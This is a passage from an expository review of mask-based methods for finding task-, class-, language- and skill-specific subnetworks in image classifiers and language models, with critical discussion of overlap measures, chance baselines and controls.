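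The researchers used two sizes of ResNet50 and three pairs of rules built from "inside", "contact" and "number" (how many shapes there are). They also trained BERT-Small, a language model, to find the odd sentence out by whether words were singular or plural. These experiments covered 16 combinations of network, task and part. In all 16, the subnetwork performed significantly better on its own part than on the other. But when the researchers removed the subnetwork, the difference in performance between the two parts was significant in only 8.

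The results for number and contact were mixed. Removing the contact mask from ResNet50 hurt contact much more than number, but removing the number mask affected both about equally. Lepori and colleagues concluded that contact has a small, modular subnetwork and that number is more spread out. However, the contact subnetwork was small in only one of their three networks. In another, the contact masks kept about 8 million weights, roughly 40% of those available, while the number masks kept 260,000 to 440,000, or less than 2%.

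In the most useful control, Lepori and colleagues ran the same mask search on untrained networks with random weights. They again found subnetworks that could do one part of the task but not the other, so a mask can be sufficient and selective even if the network has learned nothing.

Removing the masks left the random ResNet50s at chance on everything, which isn't surprising because an untrained network can't do the task. In random BERT-Small networks, what remained often did better on the part of the task whose mask was removed, the opposite of what a modular network should do. Most results from trained networks differed significantly from these controls, but three did not, including the one for number.

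Even this comparison somewhat favours the trained networks. For each trained network, the researchers tried up to 24 combinations of search settings and chose the one that produced the largest difference after removal. They then used those settings for the random networks. A fairer control would tune the settings separately for the random networks.

Lepori and colleagues also compared the masks in one network whose parts were clearly separate. Repeated masks for the same part overlapped a lot, while masks for different parts overlapped little. Removing the masks led to the same conclusion, which gives some support to treating low overlap as a sign of separate parts in this case.

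### One filter that responds to two kinds of picture

Two classes can use the same channel for the same reason or for different ones. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, studied a channel near the end of AlexNet's convolutional layers that responds strongly to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The faces and cylinders may share a visual feature that people don't notice, or the channel may combine two unrelated detectors.

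To find out, they made one mask for the terriers and one for the cylinders. The masks select kernels, the small grids of weights that connect one channel to another. The procedure was:

1. Collect the image patches that activate the channel most strongly, and separate the terriers from the cylinders.
2. Score each kernel on one group by multiplying its output by the gradient of the channel's response, which estimates how much the response depends on it.
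3. Keep the highest-scoring kernels, at 70 levels from 50% down to 0.5%.
4. Measure how well the remaining circuit reproduces the channel's original response to each group.

As pruning continued, the terrier circuit lost its response to cylinders well before its response to terriers, and the cylinder circuit did the reverse. If both responses came from one shared feature, each circuit should have preserved both. The two circuits used mostly the same kernels in the first layer and increasingly different ones after that.

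Hamblin and colleagues then divided the patches into two random halves, each with both terriers and cylinders. The circuits for these halves overlapped heavily in every layer, and each preserved the response to the other half's patches. Most studies of class masks lack this kind of random-group control. Here it shows that the terrier and cylinder circuits differ because of what the pictures contain, not because any two sets of pictures give different masks.

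The experiment tests sufficiency and selectivity. To test necessity, we would remove the terrier kernels from the full network and check that the channel still responds to cylinders. The researchers picked this channel because the images that activate it most strongly fell into distinct groups, so it may not be typical. They found the same separation in a channel that responds to monkey faces and written text.

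A mask over whole channels would count this channel as shared between terriers and cylinders, although the kernels leading to it are largely separate. Some of the overlap between classes that Wang et al. and Hu et al. found could be of this kind.

Another channel in the same study responds to circles. The researchers drew quarter-circle arcs at many angles and sizes, and made a circuit from the channel's response to a single arc. The circuit responded to arcs of other sizes at the same angle, but not to arcs at other angles. Circuits for two different angles had an overlap below 0.1. Detecting an arc at one angle is much like detecting it at another, so here too the network uses different weights for similar jobs.

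Sometimes the remaining circuit is small enough to understand from a diagram. For one channel in AlexNet's third layer, 13 of 12,864 kernels were enough to produce a response that closely tracked the original. A diagram of these kernels showed that the channel responds mainly to a magenta dot to the right of centre. Researchers looking only at the images that activate it might have guessed something more complicated. None of the class masks has yielded an explanation nearly this simple.

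### Penalising weights to separate tasks

Ordinary training doesn't discourage a network from using all its weights for every task. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, tested whether an L1 penalty on the weights during training leads to more separate parts. They trained small networks with three hidden layers of 300 units to apply five rules to two numbers, a and b: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each number has seven binary digits, and each rule has its own seven output units. They ran each condition 30 times.

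To make a mask for one rule, the researchers set each of the network's 194,700 weights to zero in turn and measured how much that rule's output changed. The mask keeps the quarter of each layer's weights that changed the output most, except any that had almost no effect. They then kept only the weights in the mask and tested this subnetwork on all five rules. With the penalty, subnetworks mostly kept their performance on their own rule and did worse on the others. The pattern was similar for logical rules, arithmetic on pictures of digits, and a small transformer.

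The accuracy figures can make the networks' performance look better than it is because they count correct binary digits rather than whole answers. A network that guesses gets about half the digits right. For a square, one of the seven digits is always zero, so the network can get it right without calculating anything. In a later experiment, the weakest full network got 78% of the digits right for a(a + b). If its errors were independent, it would get the whole answer right only about 18% of the time. The researchers also chose and tested the masks on the same examples.

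They also tested three of these subnetworks by combining them without further training. The addition subnetwork calculated a + b, and its output went into the multiplication subnetwork along with a, to give a(a + b). With strong penalties, the combination did as well as the full network or better. It also worked without the penalty, but with much larger masks. Combining subnetworks gives better evidence that a subnetwork does its named job than testing it in its original place, because the subnetwork has to work on inputs from another subnetwork.

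### The specialisation score

Shi and colleagues summarise each layer with a score M between 0 and 1. Take a weight that belongs to at least one mask, and let p₁ to p₅ be the shares of its importance that go to the five rules. A rule gets a share of zero if the weight isn't in its mask. The weight's concentration is

z = (p₁² + … + p₅² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

The value of z is 1 for a weight that matters to only one rule, 0.375 for one that matters equally to two rules, 0.17 for three, and 0 for all five rules. M is the average of z over the layer, with more important weights counting for more.

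Without a penalty, the median M at the end of training was 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277 in the three hidden layers, so a typical important weight was about as concentrated as one that serves two or three rules equally. With a penalty of strength 5, the median in the deepest layer rose from 0.516 after 1,000 passes through the data to 0.883 after 5,000. At strength 10, it rose from 0.731 to 0.874. The second layer reached intermediate values, and the first remained much less specialised, which fits the usual finding that early layers do more general work.

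Like Jaccard overlap, M needs a correction for chance. Suppose the five masks each keep a share d of a layer's weights at random, and every weight in a mask is equally important to its rule. The average of p₁² + … + p₅² is then (1 − (1 − d)⁵)/(5d), which gives:

| Share of weights in each mask | M expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.77 |
| 5% | 0.88 |

Without a penalty, each mask keeps about a quarter of the weights, so independent masks would score about 0.51. The actual scores are well below that, which means the rules depend on the same weights more than chance would predict. This comparison with chance is stronger evidence of shared computation than the low scores alone.

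The penalty makes the masks much smaller, and smaller masks score higher by chance. Five independent masks that each keep 5% of a layer would score 0.88, almost exactly what Shi and colleagues found in the deepest layer at strength 5. There could still be specialisation, because the penalty drives most weights close to zero for every rule. The masks are therefore drawn from the same few larger weights and should overlap more than independent masks do. A better baseline would draw random masks from those larger weights. Until someone calculates it, the tests of the subnetworks themselves are better evidence than the rise in M.

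### What to expect from ordinary networks

Most image classifiers are trained without an L1 penalty. Many use an L2 penalty, usually called weight decay, which shrinks large weights but rarely makes any zero. When Shi and colleagues compared the two at the same strength, L2 gave larger masks, preserved each rule less well and produced less specialisation in the deeper layers. So we should expect class masks in an ordinary classifier to be fairly large and to share many weights.

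This doesn't rule out weights that belong to a single class. The ResNet-110 of Csordás and colleagues was trained with weight decay, yet it lost nearly all its accuracy on one class with little harm to the others. A network can have both shared and exclusive weights, and an average over all the important weights could hide a few that one class needs. Masks that keep a fixed quarter of the weights may also include many that an unpenalised network doesn't need.

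As with jointly trained masks, separate parts that appear under a strong penalty may not exist in a network trained without one.

The pruning method also affects what researchers find. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to draw a single picture, such as a skull, by predicting each pixel's colour from its position. They then pruned the networks in several ways to the same number of weights. To score the result, they changed each remaining weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed a skull. The score is the share of weights for which the answer was yes.

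Three standard pruning methods, including the lottery ticket procedure, scored 0 on all three test pictures. Another method, which removes units whose activity nearly duplicates that of another unit, scored above 0 on each. The networks were equally small, so the difference came from which connections remained. The score also depended on the number of layers, and the best number was different for each picture.

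Do and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the network builds its picture from meaningful parts, such as one weight that controls the width of the jaw. But a weight with no visible effect would also count toward a high score, because the picture would still show a skull after that weight changed. The score measures how recognizable the picture remains after small changes to the weights. Showing that any group of weights has its own job would still require tests that keep or remove whole groups.

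## Masks for languages and skills in language models

Some language models handle dozens of languages, so researchers can make a mask for each language and compare the overlaps with language families, much as they compare the overlaps of image-class masks with WordNet. Related languages tend to share an alphabet and many words, just as related image classes tend to look alike. Some pairs of languages are exceptions that can help separate the effect of script from that of ancestry. Hindi and Urdu are very similar when spoken but use different scripts, while Farsi and Arabic share a script but belong to unrelated families.

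### Masks for translation

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language Specific Sub-network for Multilingual Machine Translation*, made a mask for each translation direction, such as English to German:

1. Train one network on all the directions.
2. For each direction, train a copy further on that direction alone.
3. Remove the copy's smallest weights, 30% or 70% of them depending on the dataset. The rest form the mask.
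4. Go back to the network from step 1 and retrain it jointly under the masks, as in *Routing the Lottery*.

They tested this on translation between English and 18 other languages. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one, rose by 1.2 points on average in the smaller of two networks. It fell by 2.4 points with random masks, so the choice of weights matters here.

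The researchers then compared masks on a smaller dataset with eight languages besides English. They measured similarity as the share of one mask's weights that the other also keeps. Each mask kept 30% of the weights, so independent masks would score 0.30. For translations both out of and into English, masks were more similar for closer languages, such as Spanish and Italian, than for distant ones, such as Spanish and Hebrew.

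The pattern disappeared across translation directions. The English-to-Dutch mask did not necessarily share more with the Dutch-to-English mask than with the English-to-German one. The network's encoder processes the original sentence and its decoder produces the translation, so Dutch input and Dutch output use different weights. Similarly, Csordás and colleagues found that their two additions, which had separate inputs and outputs, shared few weights.

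These eight languages can't show whether family or script matters more. Spanish, Italian, German, Dutch and Polish are all European languages written in the Latin alphabet, while Arabic, Hebrew and Farsi are non-European languages written in other scripts. Lin and colleagues group Farsi with Arabic and Hebrew as similar languages, although Farsi is Indo-European, like Spanish and German. If Farsi's mask is closest to the Arabic one, that is evidence for script or borrowed words rather than family. The amount of training data is a less likely explanation, because Polish had less than Arabic or Hebrew.

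The larger dataset would allow a better test:

| Pair | Family | Script |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish and Kazakh | Same (Turkic) | Different |
| Russian and Polish | Same (Slavic) | Different |
| Kazakh and Russian | Different | Same (Cyrillic) |
| Turkish and Romanian | Different | Same (Latin) |

If language family matters more than script, the masks for the first two pairs should overlap more than those for the last two. The researchers made masks for all these languages but analysed similarity only on the smaller dataset.

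They also tested the masks by swapping them. The network had never trained on French to Chinese, so they combined the encoder part of the French-to-English mask with the decoder part of the English-to-Chinese one. This scored 32.0 BLEU, compared with 5.5 for the ordinary network. Replacing the French encoder mask with the Czech one lowered the score only to 30.5, but replacing the Chinese decoder mask with the Spanish one lowered it to 7.1. The "French" encoder mask therefore isn't specific to French. The decoder mask matters much more, perhaps partly because it signals which language to write in, which the ordinary network often got wrong.

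### Overlap between eleven languages

*Discovering Language-neutral Sub-networks in Multilingual Language Models* (Foroutan, Banaei and colleagues, 2022) reports the comparisons that most of the image studies lack. The researchers used mBERT, a model with about 110 million weights, pretrained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. For up to eleven languages, they made masks for three tasks: filling in missing words, finding names, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They made the masks by iterative magnitude pruning, resetting the surviving weights to their pretrained values after each round.

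At 50% sparsity, independent masks would have a Jaccard overlap of 33%. Masks from repeated runs in the same language overlapped by 98.7% for finding names and 92.2% for each of the other two tasks. Masks from different languages overlapped much less, although the researchers describe their overlap as high. Language therefore affects the mask more than variation between runs does.

Overlap between languages also varied widely by task, and was highest for finding names and lowest for filling in missing words. For finding names and comparing sentences, overlap rose in the higher layers, whereas in most image classifiers it falls with depth. This makes sense if sharing depends on how similar the inputs and outputs are across languages. The input words differ between languages, but the answer "this sentence follows from that one" is the same in every language. For filling in missing words, both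 the input and the output are language-specific, and overlap rose until the middle layers and then fell.

High overlap did not always mean that one language's subnetwork worked for another. Foroutan and colleagues trained each language's subnetwork on another language and compared it with that language's own. The English and French subnetworks did about as well as other languages' own subnetworks at comparing sentences. No subnetwork matched a language's own at finding names, although most languages kept about 98% of their performance.

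The shared pretrained weights may explain this. If training the model to find names hardly changed which weights were largest, overlap would be high both between languages and between runs. Pruning mBERT by weight size without any further training would test this. If the resulting mask overlapped just as much with the French and Chinese masks, the overlap would be little evidence of how the model handles names.

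The amount of data also seems to matter. The Urdu and Swahili subnetworks for comparing sentences transferred worse than the others. Both languages have fewer than 200,000 Wikipedia articles, while the others have millions. Transfer also got worse for every language tested when sparsity rose from 50% to 80%. The researchers conclude that heavy pruning removes weights that serve many languages and keeps those that one language and task need.

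### Which training examples a subnetwork relies on

In *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks*, Choenni, Shutova and Garrette (2023) asked whether a German subnetwork relies more on German training examples than the full model does. Their masks keep or remove whole attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. For each language, they repeatedly removed the least important 10% of heads, stopping when performance fell to 95% of the original.

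They then compared the gradient for a test sentence with the gradients for 10,000 training examples in five languages. If two gradients point in similar directions, a training step that helps with one example also helps with the other. For each test sentence, they counted how many of the 100 most helpful training examples came from each language.

Applying a language's own mask usually raised that language's share, but only by 1 to 8 percentage points. Three random masks of the same size never raised the German share on a paraphrasing task, so the effect isn't simply a result of having fewer heads. On product reviews, the German mask raised the German share from 33% to 35% and the English share from 17% to 24%, so the German subnetwork seems to serve German and English together at least as much as German alone.

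On the sentence-comparison task, the German and Russian masks shared all their heads with the English one. German is a Germanic language like English, but Russian is Slavic and uses another alphabet, so language family and script can't explain the overlap. Choenni and colleagues also trained the model further under the masks, as in the translation study. This sometimes made the subnetworks less specialised, because they drew more on other languages.

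### Family, script, vocabulary or data

Most newer studies look for language-specific neurons instead of making masks. A common method, LAPE, measures how often each neuron is active in each language and selects those active mostly in one language or a few. A mask for Hindi keeps everything the model needs for Hindi, including parts it uses for every language, whereas a list of Hindi neurons leaves those shared parts out. Two languages can therefore have very similar masks but almost no language-specific neurons in common.

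The overlap between language masks often follows language families. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 12 languages and reports higher overlap between related languages than unrelated ones in every model it tested. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) found a similar tendency in two older models, Mistral and Vicuna. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), English and French overlapped more with each other than either did with Chinese, but English and French also share an alphabet and thousands of words, which may explain some of the overlap.

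Other results point to script, vocabulary or data:

- *Language Arithmetics* (2025) compared 21 languages and found high overlap within families, but very little between languages with Latin and non-Latin scripts. Hindi was among the latter, although it is Indo-European, like English and French.
- In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025), Chinese overlapped with Japanese, which is unrelated but uses many of the same characters. Haitian Creole, which takes most of its vocabulary from French, overlapped with French.
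- The same paper found overlap among Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili. These languages come from three continents and have little in common except that models see little text in any of them.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) test the role of script most directly in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They took sentences in languages such as Hindi and Chinese and automatically rewrote them in Latin letters, keeping the language, words and grammar the same. They then found the language-specific neurons for each version and measured the Jaccard overlap between the two sets.

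In Llama-3.2-1B, overlap between the neurons for the original and rewritten text was typically below 0.3. The rewritten text also shared almost no neurons with English, so the model wasn't simply processing it as English. Shuffling the words within each sentence had a much smaller effect, with overlap with the unshuffled text often above 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and languages in Cyrillic script. The separation between scripts also appeared in models with 8 and 9 billion weights, which handled the rewritten text better.

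This is strong evidence that these neurons respond more to the form of the text than to the language. But it doesn't fully separate script from vocabulary, because a language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and rewriting Hindi in Latin letters replaces nearly all of them. The new tokens may be rare in the training data. The evidence also doesn't show that masks for the two versions would differ as much. Verma and colleagues found that the neurons that mattered most for generating text were the ones that didn't change with its form, and a mask would probably keep those.

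Some language models have many small subnetworks, called experts, in each layer and use only a few for each token. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) removed experts from one such model, GPT-OSS, separately for translation from English into each of four languages. Overlap between the resulting masks, or sets of remaining experts, was far above a random baseline at every pruning level. The baseline was calculated separately for each layer, which avoids the false matches that pooling layers can produce. But all four tasks start from English, so some of the shared experts may be there to process the English input.

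Mask overlap tends to be higher within language families, but much of this probably comes from shared scripts and words. To separate the causes, researchers would need to compare many pairs of languages and control for script, shared tokens and data volume together.

### Skills and module communities

Skills are harder to define than languages because one question may require several skills. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) tested whether three Llama-family models (Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna) group skills as psychologists do. The models date from 2023 and are several generations old by 2026.

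The researchers started with 53 skills in four categories: memory (including attention), executive function, language and social cognition. They then:

1. collected 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and had GPT-3.5 list the skills needed for up to 100 questions in each;
2. pruned each model separately for each set, using estimates of how much the loss would change without each weight;
3. calculated how important each module was for each set of questions;
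4. combined the results of steps 1 and 3 to link skills to modules;
5. connected two skills more strongly the more they relied on the same modules, and used a standard algorithm to divide the skills into groups called communities.

A module here is an entire weight matrix, such as one of the four attention matrices in a layer. Its importance for a set of questions is

(1 − change in accuracy after pruning) × share of the module's weights kept

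If pruning changes accuracy on a question set by 0.10 and keeps 80% of a module, the module's importance for that set is (1 − 0.10) × 0.8 = 0.72. If 60 of the set's questions need reasoning, the set adds 60 × 0.72 = 43.2 to the link between reasoning and the module. The total link is the sum over all 174 sets.

To compare the communities with the four categories, Bhandari and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index. The ordinary Rand index is the share of pairs on which two groupings agree, either by putting both members together or by keeping them apart. The adjusted version corrects for chance:

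(Rand index − expected Rand index) / (1 − expected Rand index)

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. Suppose the categories are {planning, reasoning} and {reading, writing}, but the model's communities are {planning, reading} and {reasoning, writing}. The groupings agree on only two of the six pairs of skills, planning–writing and reasoning–reading, which both keep apart, so the Rand index is 2/6, or 0.33. Random groups of the same sizes would average 0.56, so the adjusted index is (0.33 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or −0.5.

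For the real communities, the index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 across all three models, both pruning methods and every sparsity level. The communities matched the psychological categories no better than random groups do.

The models may still have separate parts for separate skills. The categories may not suit a language model, since the 53 skills include auditory processing speed and echoic memory, the brief memory of sounds. The method also measures only the share of each matrix that a mask keeps. Two masks that each keep 80% of a matrix get the same value even if they keep different weights, so the method could miss a real division inside a matrix.

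The researchers also divided the modules into communities and found that each had a distinct mix of skills. The algorithm grouped modules by the skills they were linked to, so some difference between communities was guaranteed. A fairer test would form the communities using half of the question sets and compare their skills on the other half.

The researchers also ran a more practical test using fine-tuning. For each community, they chose question sets that matched its skills and trained only its modules on them. They compared this with training an equal number of randomly chosen modules, all the modules, or none. Training the community's modules changed the weights most but gave no clear gain in accuracy over training the random ones. Training all the modules gave the highest accuracy.

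However, each random module was the same kind of matrix as the matching one, only one or two layers away. If neighbouring layers have similar functions, the comparison could miss a real advantage of the matching modules. Still, identifying the modules linked to a skill didn't help to improve it, and improving skills is one of the main practical reasons to look for such modules.

### Task circuits in weight-sparse models

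Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied narrow skills, using 20 Python tasks that each have exactly two possible answers, such as a single or a double quotation mark. They made the models sparse by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step, gradually increasing the number of zeros. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The method for isolating a task's circuit gives each node in the trained model, such as a neuron or one channel of an attention head, a number that determines whether the node stays. Training then adjusts these numbers to keep as few nodes as possible while holding the task loss at 0.15. This is close to the mask searches in image classifiers, except that removed nodes are fixed at their average activity instead of zero.

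The sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Ordinary training may spread a task over more weights than the task needs, so a large mask in an ordinary network doesn't necessarily mean that the task is complicated.

Some findings carried over to ordinary, dense models. Long lists caused bracket-counting mistakes both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. The researchers also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small added layers that translate activity between the two. Changing the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text made the dense model much more likely to use the other mark. These translation experiments are preliminary and cover only two tasks.

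The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, so the researchers don't expect the method to explain the most advanced models completely. For more complex tasks, the circuits also contain nodes that do several things at once.

The paper measures the size of the circuits and explains how three of them work, but doesn't test whether similar tasks have similar circuits. OpenAI released the models and all the pruned circuits, so other researchers could test this without training anything. With only 20 tasks, they would need to decide which tasks count as similar before looking at the overlaps.

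### Starting without labels

All these methods start with a list of languages, skills or tasks and look for the weights that belong to each. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead divide a model's weights into simple components without using any categories, then investigate what each component does.

Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simpler matrices:

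W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term, called a subcomponent, detects one pattern in its input, v, and adds one pattern to the output, u. With u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 0, 1), for example, the term is a matrix with rows (3, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 2). A second network looks at the model's activity and gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. Training pursues several goals at once:

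- The subcomponents should add up to the original weights.
- As few as possible should be important for any one token, and each should be important for few tokens.
- The model's output should stay the same when the program weakens the unimportant ones in any combination.

For the last goal, the program multiplies each subcomponent by a number between g and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 is unchanged, while one with g = 0 can stay the same, shrink by any amount or disappear. Some multipliers are random, and the program chooses others to do as much damage as possible.

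The researchers applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token. Many had recognisable roles, such as detecting opening brackets or the first character of an emoticon like ":)". Changing what one emoticon subcomponent writes made the model favour surprised faces such as ":o". An ordinary fine-tuning method did this with fewer side effects when it had 947 examples, so the edit is more useful as evidence of what the subcomponent does than as a way to change a model.

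Bushnaq and colleagues make two objections to learned masks that also apply to class masks. The first is that a mask may work only when all the weights outside it are fully removed. Suppose two weights add 4 and −4 to the "cat" score. Removing both changes nothing, so the search leaves them out of the cat mask. But removing only the first lowers the score by 4, and halving it lowers the score by 2. The mask therefore omits two weights that affect the full network's answer.

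In their own model, for example, they looked for the subcomponents needed to close an angled bracket after "< u , v". With the rest simply switched off, a circuit of 14 made the right prediction, but it failed completely when the program partly restored the other subcomponents in a harmful combination. A circuit that had to withstand such combinations was far larger, with 162 subcomponents for predicting the bracket right after "u", two tokens earlier in the text.

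This objection is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it on class masks. An easy test would be to multiply each weight outside the cat mask by a random number between 0 and 1 and check whether the network still recognises cats. A worst-case search would be a harder test.

The second objection is that masks treat each weight as a single unit, but one weight may serve several mechanisms. A weight of 0.9 could be the sum of 0.5 from one subcomponent and 0.4 from another. If the network needs the first to recognize cats and the second to recognize dogs, both masks keep the weight and it counts as shared, even though the two classes use different mechanisms.

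VPD doesn't fully meet its own standard either. When the program had 20 steps to find a harmful combination, the model's predictions stayed fairly close to the original's, with a divergence of 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. The divergence rose to 3.8 with 80 steps and 40 with 320. Even with random multipliers, the model predicted text only about as well as the original had after 27% of its training. The researchers think complete robustness may be an unreasonable requirement, since a search can exploit tiny effects that rarely matter, but they haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

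The method could still provide a new test of semantic alignment. Researchers could record which subcomponents are important for text in each language, or for pictures of each class in a vision model, and compare the overlaps with language families or WordNet. All the categories would use the same set of subcomponents, and none would need its own pruning run. Researchers would have to control for script when comparing languages and for appearance when comparing image classes.
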